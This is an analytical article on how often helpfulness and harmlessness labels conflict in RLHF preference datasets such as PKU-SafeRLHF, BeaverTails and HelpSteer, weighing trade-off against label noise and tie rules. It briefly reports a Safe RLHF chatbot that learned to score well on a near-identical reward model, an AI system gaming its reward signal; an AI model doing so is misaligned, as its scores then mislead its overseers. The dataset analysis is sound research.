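# How often helpfulness and harmlessness labels disagree, and whether that reflects trade-off or noise

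## What do the two labels record, and when do they disagree?

Developers judge a language model's answers partly by their helpfulness and harmlessness. Many chatbots are trained on human judgements in a stage known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This stage uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks the better answer. Some datasets give each pair two labels, one for the more helpful answer and one for the safer. The two labels often mark different answers, but published rates of disagreement vary widely, from 2.5% of pairs to about 60%, even for closely related data. Even an agreed rate would not show whether the two goals conflict or the annotators, the people who supply the labels, were inconsistent.

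Developers use preference pairs in two main ways. The first is to train a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives any answer a single score. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) describes how training pushes the preferred answer's score above its rival's. The finished reward model then scores new answers while the chatbot trains. The usual assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The second way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form, which uses the chatbot's own probabilities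 in place of the score. Training widens the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities, each measured relative to a frozen copy of the model.

### Why collect two verdicts

When a request is dangerous, an annotator who must give one overall verdict has to decide alone how much danger outweighs how much usefulness, and two careful people can decide differently. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, therefore collected separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness, so that the tension between the two goals would not affect the feedback. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness verdicts and a "cost model" on the harmlessness verdicts. They then weighed the goals explicitly, by tuning the chatbot to score as high as possible on the reward model while keeping its average cost under a set limit. When they also collected single overall verdicts for comparison,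 the annotators agreed with one another less often.

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, also report that ranking helpfulness and harmlessness separately improved the finished chatbot. With GPT-4 as judge, a chatbot trained on separate rankings beat the starting model in about 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness. A chatbot trained on a composite ranking beat it in 65% and 69%. They attribute the difference to the ambiguity of the composite ranking, but the two chatbots were also trained with different algorithms, so the comparison cannot show how much the labels contributed.

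Fewer datasets than one might expect label the same pair of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, an older and widely used dataset, uses different conversations for each. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) says that crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply in open-ended conversations for the helpfulness part. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one. Each pair has only one label, so nobody can compute from the human labels how often the two standards disagree on the same pair.

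In early consultations, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could have trouble understanding the "artificially decoupled" standards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and wrote two guides to help them. If some annotators still let their judgment of one influence their judgment of the other, the two labels probably agree more often than they would if annotators applied each standard separately.

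### How the pairs came about

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, the two main datasets for this question, come from overlapping teams at Peking University. The prompts in BeaverTails are mostly opening questions from red-teaming conversations, in which people deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave. The answers come from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers made by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and replies. Ji and colleagues ran it at a high randomness setting to get several different answers to each prompt. Alpaca-7B suited the purpose because it produces both harmless and harmful answers to the same prompt, which is the reason Dai and colleagues give for choosing it in their own work.

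In the first stage, annotators labelled each answer safe or unsafe, judging it together with its question. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 harm categories, such as privacy violation or self-harm. In the second stage, annotators saw the answers to a question with their safety labels attached and ranked them twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger release has 333,963 safety labels, about 55% of them "unsafe", and 361,903 compared pairs of answers.

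Ji and colleagues adopted this scheme after their first one failed. For the first two weeks, annotators did everything in one pass, and they disagreed so much with the researchers about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless that a large part of the rankings was unusable. Sticking points included gun control, marijuana, and how far a factual error should count against harmlessness. Ji and colleagues then split the judgement into 14 narrower questions, which helped.

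The team also required the harmlessness ranking to place every safe answer above every unsafe one. This affects disagreement counts because, when one answer is labeled safe and the other unsafe, those labels determine the ranking. A mistaken safety label then produces a mistaken ranking unless the second annotator flags it.

In the successor dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), language models wrote most of the prompts: 63.6% came from a 70-billion-parameter Alpaca model and 14.0% from WizardLM-30B-Uncensored. The team instructed them to write questions that would break a written safety guideline, at three levels of severity. Three Alpaca models of 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote the answers. For each first answer, the team generated ten more candidates, kept the three least similar to it in meaning, discarded garbled text and chose one of the rest at random. This selection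 tends to make the two answers in a pair differ more than two random answers from the model would.

The dataset has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 answers with safety labels (now covering 19 harm categories) and 166,800 preference labels. The preference labels include single overall verdicts as well as separate ones for helpfulness and harmlessness. The largest change is that GPT-4 now gives annotators a recommended label and an analysis before they decide, and also makes the first inspection of finished batches. Ji and colleagues introduced this because human labels had stayed inconsistent even after extensive training. It probably makes the labels more consistent, but two annotators who agree may both be following GPT-4's recommendation.

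Both datasets consist largely of harmful requests put to weak models with little safety training, so there is no reason to expect their conflict rates to hold for ordinary questions.

### What counts as helpful and what counts as safe

The PKU-SafeRLHF guidelines rank three criteria for helpfulness. The first is accuracy. Annotators prefer an answer that gets the question right over one that does not, and they mark the pair invalid if both are wrong. The second is information, meaning relevant detail without padding, and annotators prefer the more concise of two equally informative answers. The third is following instructions, for instance on format or tone.

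Annotators apply these tests to harmful requests too. In one worked example, both answers refuse, and the one that includes an explanation and safety advice is rated more helpful than the bare "Sorry, I can't help you." In another, both answers explain how to steal corporate secrets, and the shorter one is rated more helpful. None of the worked examples for helpfulness compares a refusal with an answer that complies, which is where guidance would matter most.

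BeaverTails defines helpfulness differently from PKU-SafeRLHF. Ji and colleagues told annotators to ignore correctness, safety, law and morality when ranking helpfulness, because "what is important is to get the job done". If someone asks for a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan is the more helpful answer. An annotator following this rule should nearly always prefer the response that complies, whereas the PKU-SafeRLHF rule leaves more room to reward a well-informed warning.

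The two sets of guidelines are closer on safety. Annotators judge the question and the answer together, so a safe reply to a dangerous question counts as safe. PKU-SafeRLHF treats safety as independent of accuracy, information and instruction following, but adds that it "often conflicts" with them when the request is unsafe. Its example is an answer to a question about making a bomb that is perfect on the other three dimensions. The better such an answer does on them, the less safe it is. This is a fair description of a trade-off, but it also gives annotators a reason to expect opposite verdicts, and that expectation might itself produce a few disagreements.

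In BeaverTails, a flat refusal is safe, but an answer that adds guidance, facts and the legal position is safer. Much of that material would also make the answer more helpful, so the two standards partly overlap among safe answers. Comparing two unsafe answers takes the finest judgement. PKU-SafeRLHF annotators must say which is safer even when both fall in the same severity level, unless the contents are highly similar. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (2026) counts 32,656 pairs (44%) with two unsafe answers in a PKU-SafeRLHF release of 73,907 pairs. In those pairs both answers have the same safety label, so only the annotator's comparison shows which is safer.

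### Two printed cases

Ji and colleagues print two pairs in full, one where the verdicts agree and one where they do not.

In the first example, the user's company faces a government lawsuit, and the user asks how to bribe an official without leaving evidence. Answer A suggests a method and is labeled unsafe, with a severity of "moderate harm". Answer B warns that bribery is illegal, says there may be lawful ways to settle, and recommends a lawyer. It is labeled safe. The annotators preferred B for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

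The helpfulness verdict is the surprising one, since A does what the user asked. Under the BeaverTails rule, A would probably have won on helpfulness, and the two labels would have disagreed. But B does offer the user another way out of the lawsuit. The annotation diagram in the conference version of *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) pairs a one-line refusal with an answer that complies, and labels the compliant answer "better" and the refusal "safer". Whether a refusal loses on helpfulness seems to depend on what else the response offers the user.

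In the second case, the user wants to break into a government database and steal classified information. Both answers comply, and both are labeled unsafe, with the highest severity level and the same two harm categories. They describe much the same approach, but A covers it at greater length. The annotators judged A more helpful and B safer.

### Three meanings of conflict

A conflicting pair is a preference pair on which two standards favour different answers, as in the hacking case but not the bribery case. The conflict rate is the share of conflicting pairs in a dataset, under a stated rule for ties. The annotation rules already remove some near-ties. In PKU-SafeRLHF, answers that differ only trivially count as unmarkable, and in BeaverTails, annotators can mark fully equal answers as very uncertain.

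Researchers also use "conflict" more narrowly, for pairs in which the more helpful answer is labeled unsafe and the other is labeled safe. Dai and colleagues illustrate their method with a pair of answers to a question about how to become a serial killer. One refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other is complete and well organized. Because BeaverTails always ranks safe answers above unsafe ones, every such pair in it is also a conflict in the broader sense. The narrower definition leaves out conflicts in which both answers are unsafe, as in the hacking case, or both are safe, so it gives an equal or lower rate.

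A third usage replaces the annotators with reward models. Vu and colleagues call a pair conflicting when the difference in score, R(A) − R(B), is positive for one objective and negative for another. Only the sign matters, so a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one. Two scores are almost never exactly equal, so this method counts pairs that a human would have called ties as agreements or conflicts. Errors in the reward models also affect the count. With more than two objectives, a clash between any two makes the pair conflicting, so conflicts become more likely as objectives are added.

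Score conflicts have some connection to human verdicts. *GD²PO* (2026), for example, grades answers with helpfulness and safety models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. But the scores generalise from those labels to new answers, so a rate of opposite-signed scores doesn't measure the same thing as a rate of opposite human rankings.

### Trade-off or label noise

The hacking case has two possible explanations. It may reflect a trade-off, where no available answer is best on both standards and choosing a better answer on one means accepting a worse answer on the other. Answer A describes the attack in more detail, which makes it both more helpful to the user and more dangerous. If the disagreement reflects a trade-off, other annotators would mostly give the same pair of labels.

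The conflict may instead reflect label noise, the part of a label that would change if the same annotator, or another equally qualified one, were asked the question again. The two answers share a severity level, their harm categories and most of their content. A second annotator might well find A safer or B more helpful, and either change would remove the conflict. The printed case includes only one verdict on each standard, which is not enough to tell whether the conflict reflects a trade-off or noise.

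Within one dataset, some disagreements may reflect plain trade-offs, while others are close calls where the two labels happened to favour different answers. Trade-off and noise can even both affect a single pair, if one answer really is slightly more dangerous but annotators notice this only somewhat more often than not. Noise can also hide trade-offs, because the labels agree when the two standards favour different answers and an annotator gets one of the two labels wrong. So the conflict rate alone does not establish whether the two goals conflict.

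## How often do the labels disagree in PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails?

Published shares of conflicting pairs in these datasets differ by a factor of more than twenty. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that helpfulness and harmlessness favour different answers in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) reports 2.5% for PKU-SafeRLHF. Vu and colleagues took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, had newer models answer them, and found conflicts in 50–60% of the pairs they selected.

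| Count | Pairs | Helpfulness verdict | Safety verdict | Ties | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | "BeaverTails", probably the roughly 10,000 pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | Label in the dataset | Label in the dataset for the safer answer | Impossible | 53.83% |
| Vu and colleagues | New answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, chosen by a selection rule | Reward model | Cost model | Very rare | 50–60% |
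| Liu and Yan | 73,907 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness preference | Separate safety score for each answer | Count as agreement | 2.5% |

### The 53.83% figure

Li and colleagues label each pair −1 or +1 on each objective, depending on which answer is preferred on that objective. They have no 0 label for ties, so one of two equally safe refusals is still labelled safer. With two objectives, the conflict rate is the share of pairs in which the answer labelled more helpful is also labelled less safe.

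Li and colleagues call their training data BeaverTails-10K, but their appendix links that name to a file called PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. Their "BeaverTails-30K", which supplied 500 test questions, is PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They report the 53.83% without a sample size. They probably counted the 10K file, since that is the one they split into 9,000 pairs for training and 1,000 for validation.

If so, the figure does not describe BeaverTails itself. Both 53.83% and 2.5% would then come from files in the PKU-SafeRLHF series, so a difference between BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF could not explain the gap.

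Sampling error cannot explain it either, because with 10,000 pairs the margin of error is about plus or minus one percentage point. In the pool this file represents, the more helpful answer is the less safe one slightly more than half the time.

### New answers scored by models

Vu and colleagues were testing a rule for choosing which pairs to label when labels are limited. In each of six rounds, the model in training wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 candidate pairs. They allowed 300 labels per round, each for one pair on one objective. The 50–60% figure applies to the pairs the rule picked, averaged over three models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

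That rule tends to pick conflicting pairs. It compares the model's current preference between two answers with the estimated preference under each objective, and prioritises pairs with a large gap. Suppose the probability of preferring answer A is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness. The model's own probability must then differ from one of these by at least 0.4. If both are 0.9, a model that has learned this has no gap left, and the pair loses its priority. Vu and colleagues derive this property and use it to explain why they see so many conflicts.

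They give no conflict rate for all the candidates, so it is uncertain how much selection raises the rate. But the published rates are for pairs acquired "in each round", and the first round draws its queries at random because the estimates have no labels to learn from yet. If the published rates include that round, randomly drawn pairs also conflict at least half the time, and selection adds at most ten percentage points.

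A reward model scores helpfulness and a cost model scores harmlessness, both released with Safe RLHF. In one example, a user asks for a senator's home address. One answer gives an address and the other refuses. The first scores 10.09 points higher on helpfulness and 45.38 points lower on harmlessness, so the labels clearly conflict. In another example, both answers are refusals that end with the same sentence. One scores 0.25 points lower on helpfulness and 2.69 points higher on harmlessness. This also counts as a conflict because only the sign of each difference matters, but Vu and colleagues call it uninformative and attribute the difference to phrasing.

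The training labels are less certain than this count suggests. Vu and colleagues draw each label at random, favouring the first answer with probability σ(R(A) − R(B)). For the two refusals, the helpfulness label has a 56% chance of matching the scores, and the harmlessness label has a 94% chance. The labels would therefore conflict only about 55% of the time, but the count includes this pair as a full conflict.

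The choice of reward model may also matter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, scored several chatbots with the same helpfulness model that Vu and colleagues used. On a scale from 0 to 10, a Safe RLHF chatbot got 10 and a chatbot trained only on helpfulness labels got 4.9. Another reward model from the same developers reversed the order, giving the Safe RLHF chatbot 4.2 and the other chatbot 10. Kim and colleagues conclude that the Safe RLHF chatbot had learned to score well on a model nearly identical to the first one. Vu and colleagues also trained their models with the scoring models that later evaluated them, so some conflicts in the later rounds may come from quirks of those scoring models.

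### The 2.5% figure

Liu and Yan study datasets that combine a preference between two answers with a separate score for each answer. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference is based on helpfulness and the score measures safety. A pair conflicts if the preferred answer has the lower score. All other pairs, including ties, count as "matching".

This makes sense for predicting whether DPO on the preferences will push a model towards answers with worse scores, because a tied pair contributes nothing in either direction in their analysis. But an annotator could still find one of two tied answers safer.

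The tie rule matters more when the score is coarse, because ties are then more common. Liu and Yan describe the score for safety datasets as a reward-model score, but their main text gives no details specific to PKU-SafeRLHF. Reward-model scores would rarely tie, whereas a score based on the dataset's safety labels would tie whenever both answers are safe or both are unsafe, which could be most of the time.

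### Ten pairs and several conflict rates

The table illustrates the effect with ten invented pairs. It sorts them into the four classes from *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024), which depend on whether the more helpful answer is safe and whether the less helpful one is. The last column gives an annotator's direct verdict on which of the two answers is safer.

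| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Number of pairs | Pairs in which the less helpful answer is judged safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 3 | 2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 4 | 3 |

The same annotations can give three different conflict rates. The annotator finds the less helpful answer safer in six of the ten pairs, so comparing the two verdicts gives a rate of 60%. If a researcher uses the safety labels instead, seven pairs tie because both answers have the same label. If ties count as agreement, only the pair in the second row conflicts, and the rate is 10%. If the researcher leaves the ties out, one of the remaining three pairs conflicts, and the rate is 33%.

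Ties can also arise when annotators are allowed to call a comparison too close to decide. Suppose the annotator does so for three pairs: one of the conflicts between safe answers, one of the conflicts between unsafe answers, and the one pair of unsafe answers that did not conflict. Four conflicts remain, so the rate is 40% if ties count as agreement and 57% if the researcher leaves them out.

Selection can also shift the rate the other way. If a rule selected five of the original ten pairs, and four of those five conflicted, the rate would be 80%.

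How a dataset's creators build the pairs matters for the same reason. Liu and Yan also examine pairs of model-written answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They find that the preferred answer, the one with the more detailed explanation, is the incorrect one in 71% of pairs. This is possible only if at least 71% of the pairs contain one correct and one incorrect answer. If most pairs had contained two correct answers, the rate would have been far lower, even with an equally strong preference for detail. In PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues paired answers that differ in meaning, which probably produced more pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer than random pairing would have.

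### Could ties explain the whole gap?

The 2.5% in the PKU-SafeRLHF count is about 1,850 of 73,907 pairs. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* found that both answers were unsafe in 32,656 pairs of a release that also has 73,907 pairs. If the safety score that Liu and Yan used follows the safety labels, every pair with two unsafe answers or two safe answers is a tie and counts as agreement.

This estimate assumes that the score works this way, that annotators comparing the two answers directly would produce a conflict rate of 53.83% here as well, and that they always rank a safe answer above an unsafe one. Pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer then account for 2.5 percentage points of the conflict rate, and pairs with equal labels must account for the other 51.3. Pairs with equal labels make up at most 97.5% of the data, so at least 53% of them would have to conflict. If they made up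 only 70% of the data, 73% of them would have to conflict.

Such rates are possible if many pairs resemble the hacking case, but only if annotators also nearly always find the safe answer more helpful when the other is unsafe. If 30% of pairs have one safe and one unsafe answer, annotators could find the unsafe answer more helpful in only about 8% of those pairs.

Kim and colleagues give some support for this. In their example, a user asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. One answer explains how, and the other suggests breathing exercises and talking to someone. They report that the dataset often labels answers like the second as both safer and more helpful. For their own human evaluation, they instead told annotators to label the abusive advice as helpful but harmful. The two labels for this pair would therefore agree in the dataset and conflict in their evaluation. However, they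 say only that this labeling happens "often", which is weaker evidence than a measured rate of 92% would be.

In one of their experiments, however, training on only the helpfulness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF-30K lowered a model's share of safe answers from 45% to 38%, according to a cost model. This would be surprising if those labels almost never favoured an unsafe answer over a safe one. But it is weak evidence, because preferences between two unsafe answers could also teach a model to comply with harmful requests. The 30K file may also differ from the release that Liu and Yan used.

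Alternatively, their safety score may have come from a reward model and seldom tied. The more helpful answer would then also have scored as safer in nearly all of the 73,907 pairs. That would be a remarkably close match for two judgements meant to measure different things, and it would be hard to reconcile with the 53.83%. Ties are a more likely explanation, but this cannot be confirmed from the main text of Liu and Yan.

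### Pairs whose more helpful answer is unsafe

The most useful missing number is how often the more helpful answer is labelled unsafe while the other is labelled safe. Some training methods have to find exactly these pairs. SafeDPO, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, starts from the helpfulness preferences and changes them according to the safety labels:

- If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays as it is.
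- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the method swaps them, so that the model learns to prefer the safe answer.
- If both answers are unsafe, the method drops the pair.

In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that uses the same swaps and deletions. They justify the swap by imagining a penalty for unsafe answers. Once the penalty exceeds the difference in helpfulness, the safe answer ranks higher. The rule would swap one of the ten invented pairs, drop four and keep five.

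Both teams used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs, but neither says how many pairs the rule swaps or drops. The number of swaps would give the conflict rate in the narrow sense. The swaps would be easy to count because the file is public and includes both safety labels.

Kim and colleagues report how often both, one or neither answer is safe, but for the output of trained models. They used a cost model to compare SafeDPO's answers with those of the model it started from on 798 questions. Both answers were safe in 362 cases, only SafeDPO's in 411, only the starting model's in 1, and neither in 24. These figures measure how well the training worked, so they cannot replace a breakdown of the dataset.

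In the 73,907-pair release, the more helpful answer is unsafe in at least 44% of pairs, because both answers in those pairs are unsafe. If the 2.5% is based on safety labels, adding it brings the total to about 47%. The more helpful answer can therefore be unsafe in almost half of a dataset's pairs, even when an unsafe answer is rated more helpful than a safe one in only 2.5% of them.

### How often is the more helpful answer ranked less safe?

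The best available figure is 53.83%, from Li and colleagues. Theirs is the only one of the three counts that compares a label for the more helpful answer with a label for the safer answer on pairs not selected for this purpose. It probably covers about 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K.

The 50–60% from Vu and colleagues is similar, but it is not an independent confirmation, because it comes from different answers, different judges and a different way of choosing pairs. The 2.5% from Liu and Yan measures only how often the more helpful answer has a strictly worse safety score. None of the three figures comes from comparing the two rankings in the 73,907-pair release, so the conflict rate there could be well above or below 53.83%.

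## What do the HelpSteer attributes show?

Any two standards will disagree on some pairs of answers, so a conflict rate of about 54% needs a baseline. HelpSteer, a series of datasets from NVIDIA, provides one that doesn't involve safety. Its annotators score each answer on several qualities, so we can measure how often one answer scores higher than another on one quality but lower on a different one.

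### Five scores for each answer

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected 37,120 answers to about 10,000 prompts, all written by one NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters. About 200 annotators in the United States gave each answer five scores from 0 to 4:

- Helpfulness is the overall usefulness of the answer.
- Correctness covers both factual accuracy and whether the answer does everything the prompt asked.
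- Coherence is clarity and consistency.
- Complexity is how much education the language and content call for.
- Verbosity is how long the answer is, given what the prompt called for.

Annotators scored each answer independently of the others, so researchers have to derive preference pairs from the scores. The answer with the higher score on an attribute counts as preferred on that attribute, and equal scores count as a tie.

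An example from the annotators' guidelines shows how easily ties arise. The prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One answer, which only copies the first sentence, gets 0 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, but 4 for coherence. Two proper summaries both get 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for verbosity, and differ only in complexity (3 and 2). None of the three pairs conflicts. But if annotators had to pick a winner on every attribute, an arbitrary choice between the two good summaries could easily create a conflict.

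*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five scores from HelpSteer and changed almost everything else. Most of its 10,681 prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations. Each prompt has two answers, mostly from several generations of NVIDIA models. At least three annotators scored each answer, up from one in HelpSteer. They scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a large difference in quality would produce a large difference in scores. Annotators also flagged unsafe content, but safety is still not one of the scores.

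### How closely each attribute follows helpfulness

Both papers report Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. A correlation of 1 means that the scores fall exactly on a rising line, −1 means that they fall exactly on a declining line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. Computing the correlation involves multiplying each answer's difference from the average on one score by its difference from the average on the other, averaging these products, and dividing by both standard deviations.

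| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8525 | 0.9430 |
| Coherence | 0.6348 | 0.4979 |
| Complexity | 0.2361 | 0.1805 |
| Verbosity | 0.2555 | 0.0600 |

Correctness measures almost the same thing as helpfulness. In the first version, the four other attributes together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (0.8525²), so the remaining three add almost nothing. The two scores overlap partly by definition, since both depend on whether the answer does what the user asked. The same annotator also gives both scores, so a good overall impression may raise them together.

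In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues suggest that coherence now predicts helpfulness less well, probably because nearly all the answers are coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4. They think factual accuracy then became more important in separating good answers from bad ones. They take the lower correlations for complexity and verbosity as a sign that these qualities had less influence on annotators' helpfulness ratings.

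These explanations are plausible, but the prompts, the models and the annotation procedure all changed at once, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. Using several annotators per answer also reduces label noise, which would normally strengthen a correlation. That could explain part of the rise for correctness, but it makes the fall for verbosity more surprising. The correlation between helpfulness and character count also fell, from 0.1951 to 0.0845, so a change in how annotators scored verbosity cannot fully explain the fall. My guess is that longer answers caused it. The average answer grew from 497 to 1,493 characters, and extra detail probably improves a short answer more than a long one.

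The third version has no figures that would update the table. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released overall preferences for about 40,000 pairs, on a scale from −3 to 3, with the annotators' brief written reasons. They found keywords linked to correctness in 49% of these reasons, to coherence in 50% and to verbosity in 31%. The verbosity keywords include both "concise" and "comprehensive", and the 31% does not separate them. The counts therefore show what annotators considered, but not how often two attributes favoured different answers.

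### From a correlation to a conflict rate

Under certain assumptions, a correlation r between two attributes implies a conflict rate of arccos(r)/π, where arccos(r) is the angle whose cosine is r.

The formula follows from the difference between two answers' scores on each attribute. The pair conflicts when one difference is positive and the other negative. If the scores jointly follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the two answers are drawn independently from the same pool, the two differences also have correlation r. After rescaling, they behave like the positions of one random point measured along two lines that cross at an angle of arccos(r). The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the crossing. The differences have opposite signs when it lies in either of two opposite wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges take up 2·arccos(r) of the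 full circle's 2π, which gives the formula.

Under the formula, two attributes never conflict if their correlation is 1, and conflict in 50% of pairs if it is 0. For HelpSteer2, this gives conflict rates with helpfulness of about 11% for correctness, 33% for coherence, 44% for complexity and 48% for verbosity. Even though helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, the more helpful answer would be the less correct one in about one pair in nine.

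The real scores violate the assumptions in two ways. First, a five-point scale produces many ties, while normally distributed scores never tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers alongside the scores. Its figures imply that the two answers have the same helpfulness score in about 27% of pairs. Coherence scores probably tie more often, because their average is 3.64. If scores are whole numbers, at least 64% of the answers must have the top score of 4 to reach that average.

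For example, suppose that 27% of pairs tie on helpfulness and 40% tie on some unrelated attribute, independently of each other. Only 44% of pairs then differ on both, and half of those conflict. If ties count as agreement, the conflict rate is 22%, while the formula gives 50%. But in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, annotators consistently preferred one answer when they compared the two directly. A finer scale would therefore turn some of these ties into conflicts and others into agreements.

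The second problem is that the correlations pool answers to different prompts, while a conflict is between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose one answer to an easy prompt scores 4 for helpfulness and 3 for correctness, and another scores 3 and 4. For a hard prompt, one answer scores 1 and 0, and another scores 0 and 1. The correlation across the four answers is 0.8, because both answers to the easy prompt score higher on both attributes than the answers to the hard prompt. The formula gives a conflict rate of about 20%, but both pairs conflict.

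A count by Liu and Yan allows a rough check of the formula on real data. In 7,220 HelpSteer2 pairs, they found that the answer rated more helpful was the longer one 57% of the time. The formula predicts 53% from the correlation of 0.0845 between helpfulness and character count. This is close, but the difference is too large to be sampling error. Length may be more strongly correlated with helpfulness among answers to the same prompt than across the whole dataset. The count also presumably leaves out pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, which would remove many pairs whose answers were close in quality.

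### The published rates compared with chance

A pair of responses counts as conflicting if one response scores higher on any attribute and lower on any other, so the conflict rate can be high when there are many attributes, even if the attributes are unrelated.

Suppose K unrelated attributes are each equally likely to favour answer A or answer B, with no ties. The pair avoids conflict only if all K favour A or all K favour B. Each of these outcomes has probability (1/2)^K, so their combined probability is 2^(1−K), and the conflict rate expected by chance is 1 − 2^(1−K).

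| Count | Number of attributes | Conflict rate | Rate for unrelated attributes without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | 2 | 53.83% | 50% |
| Li and colleagues, HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% | 75% |
| Li and colleagues, HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% | 87.5% |
| Li and colleagues, HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% | 93.75% |
| Vu and colleagues, helpfulness and harmlessness | 2 | 50–60% | 50% |
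| Vu and colleagues, UltraFeedback | 4 | 29–44% | 87.5% |
| Vu and colleagues, HelpSteer | 5 | 58–80% | 93.75% |

UltraFeedback contains 64,000 prompts with answers that GPT-4 scored for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Vu and colleagues applied the same method to UltraFeedback and HelpSteer as to PKU-SafeRLHF, including the selection rule that favours conflicts.

HelpSteer has the highest conflict rate in the table, at up to 80%, but five unrelated attributes would conflict even more often. The four UltraFeedback attributes conflict at half the chance rate or less, so they mostly favour the same answer. Only helpfulness and harmlessness conflict as often as two unrelated attributes would.

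In the count by Li and colleagues, the two standards disagree on 53.83% of pairs, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. By the arccos formula, that rate corresponds to a correlation of about −0.12, so the standards are weakly opposed. But an average near 50% can arise in different ways. Completely random labels would produce it, and so would a dataset in which the two standards always agree on half of the pairs and always disagree on the other half.

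The two HelpSteer counts with five attributes are far apart, at 17.94% and 58–80%. Li and colleagues based the lower figure on the dataset's own scores, and ties probably explain much of the difference. If the same rule applies to the same pairs, the conflict rate for five attributes can never be lower than the rate for any two of them. The formula gives 42% for helpfulness and verbosity alone in the original HelpSteer, so 17.94% for all five is hard to explain unless many pairs tie and count as agreement, or the attributes agree much more among answers to the same prompt. Li and colleagues do not say how they treated ties in this count, though they dropped tied pairs when they built a separate training set for correctness and verbosity.

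The paper presents its conflict rates as evidence of how severe conflicts are in current datasets, and points out that the rate grows with the number of attributes. This growth is weak evidence, because the rate can only rise or stay the same if each larger set of attributes includes the previous one. The chance rates are too high a baseline when many scores tie, but a rate of 17.94% for five attributes still suggests that the scores mostly agree or tie.

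### Is verbosity a goal?

All the HelpSteer conflict rates depend on which direction is treated as better on each attribute. The better direction is obvious for correctness and coherence, but a verbosity score describes an answer without rating its quality. Under the HelpSteer guidelines, an answer scores 4 if it is particularly long for its prompt, whether from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", and 2 if its length is adequate. The best verbosity score for many prompts is therefore probably in the middle of the scale.

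This also affects how to read the correlation of 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness. Pearson's correlation can miss a curved relation entirely. If three answers have verbosity scores of 1, 2 and 3 and helpfulness scores of 2, 4 and 2, the correlation is exactly 0, even though helpfulness depends entirely on verbosity. Verbosity in HelpSteer2 averages 2.00, so answers that are too short and answers that are too long could be cancelling each other out in the same way.

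Researchers have made opposite choices about whether to count longer responses as better or worse. Liu and Yan count them as worse, so their conflicts are the 57% of pairs in which the more helpful response is longer. If they had counted longer responses as better, the conflict rate for the same pairs would have been about 43%.

Li and colleagues treat verbosity as a benefit. They prompt a model to suggest ways to make an answer "more correct and verbose" and then to rewrite it. The example in their prompt is a question about the most common use for dill in home cooking. The rewrite in that example mentions pickles, then tzatziki, borscht and the ancient Egyptians' use of dill for digestion. It would get a higher verbosity score, but someone wondering how to use dill might well prefer just the first two sentences.

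Vu and colleagues also count higher verbosity and complexity as better. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a list of the people in an office story, with one entry for each person. One answer follows this format, while the other groups people together. The first scores higher on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and lower on complexity and verbosity. Vu and colleagues call this an informative conflict that reflects a genuine trade-off. But the user never asked for longer or more difficult text. Dropping those two attributes, or counting shorter and simpler text as better, removes the conflict.

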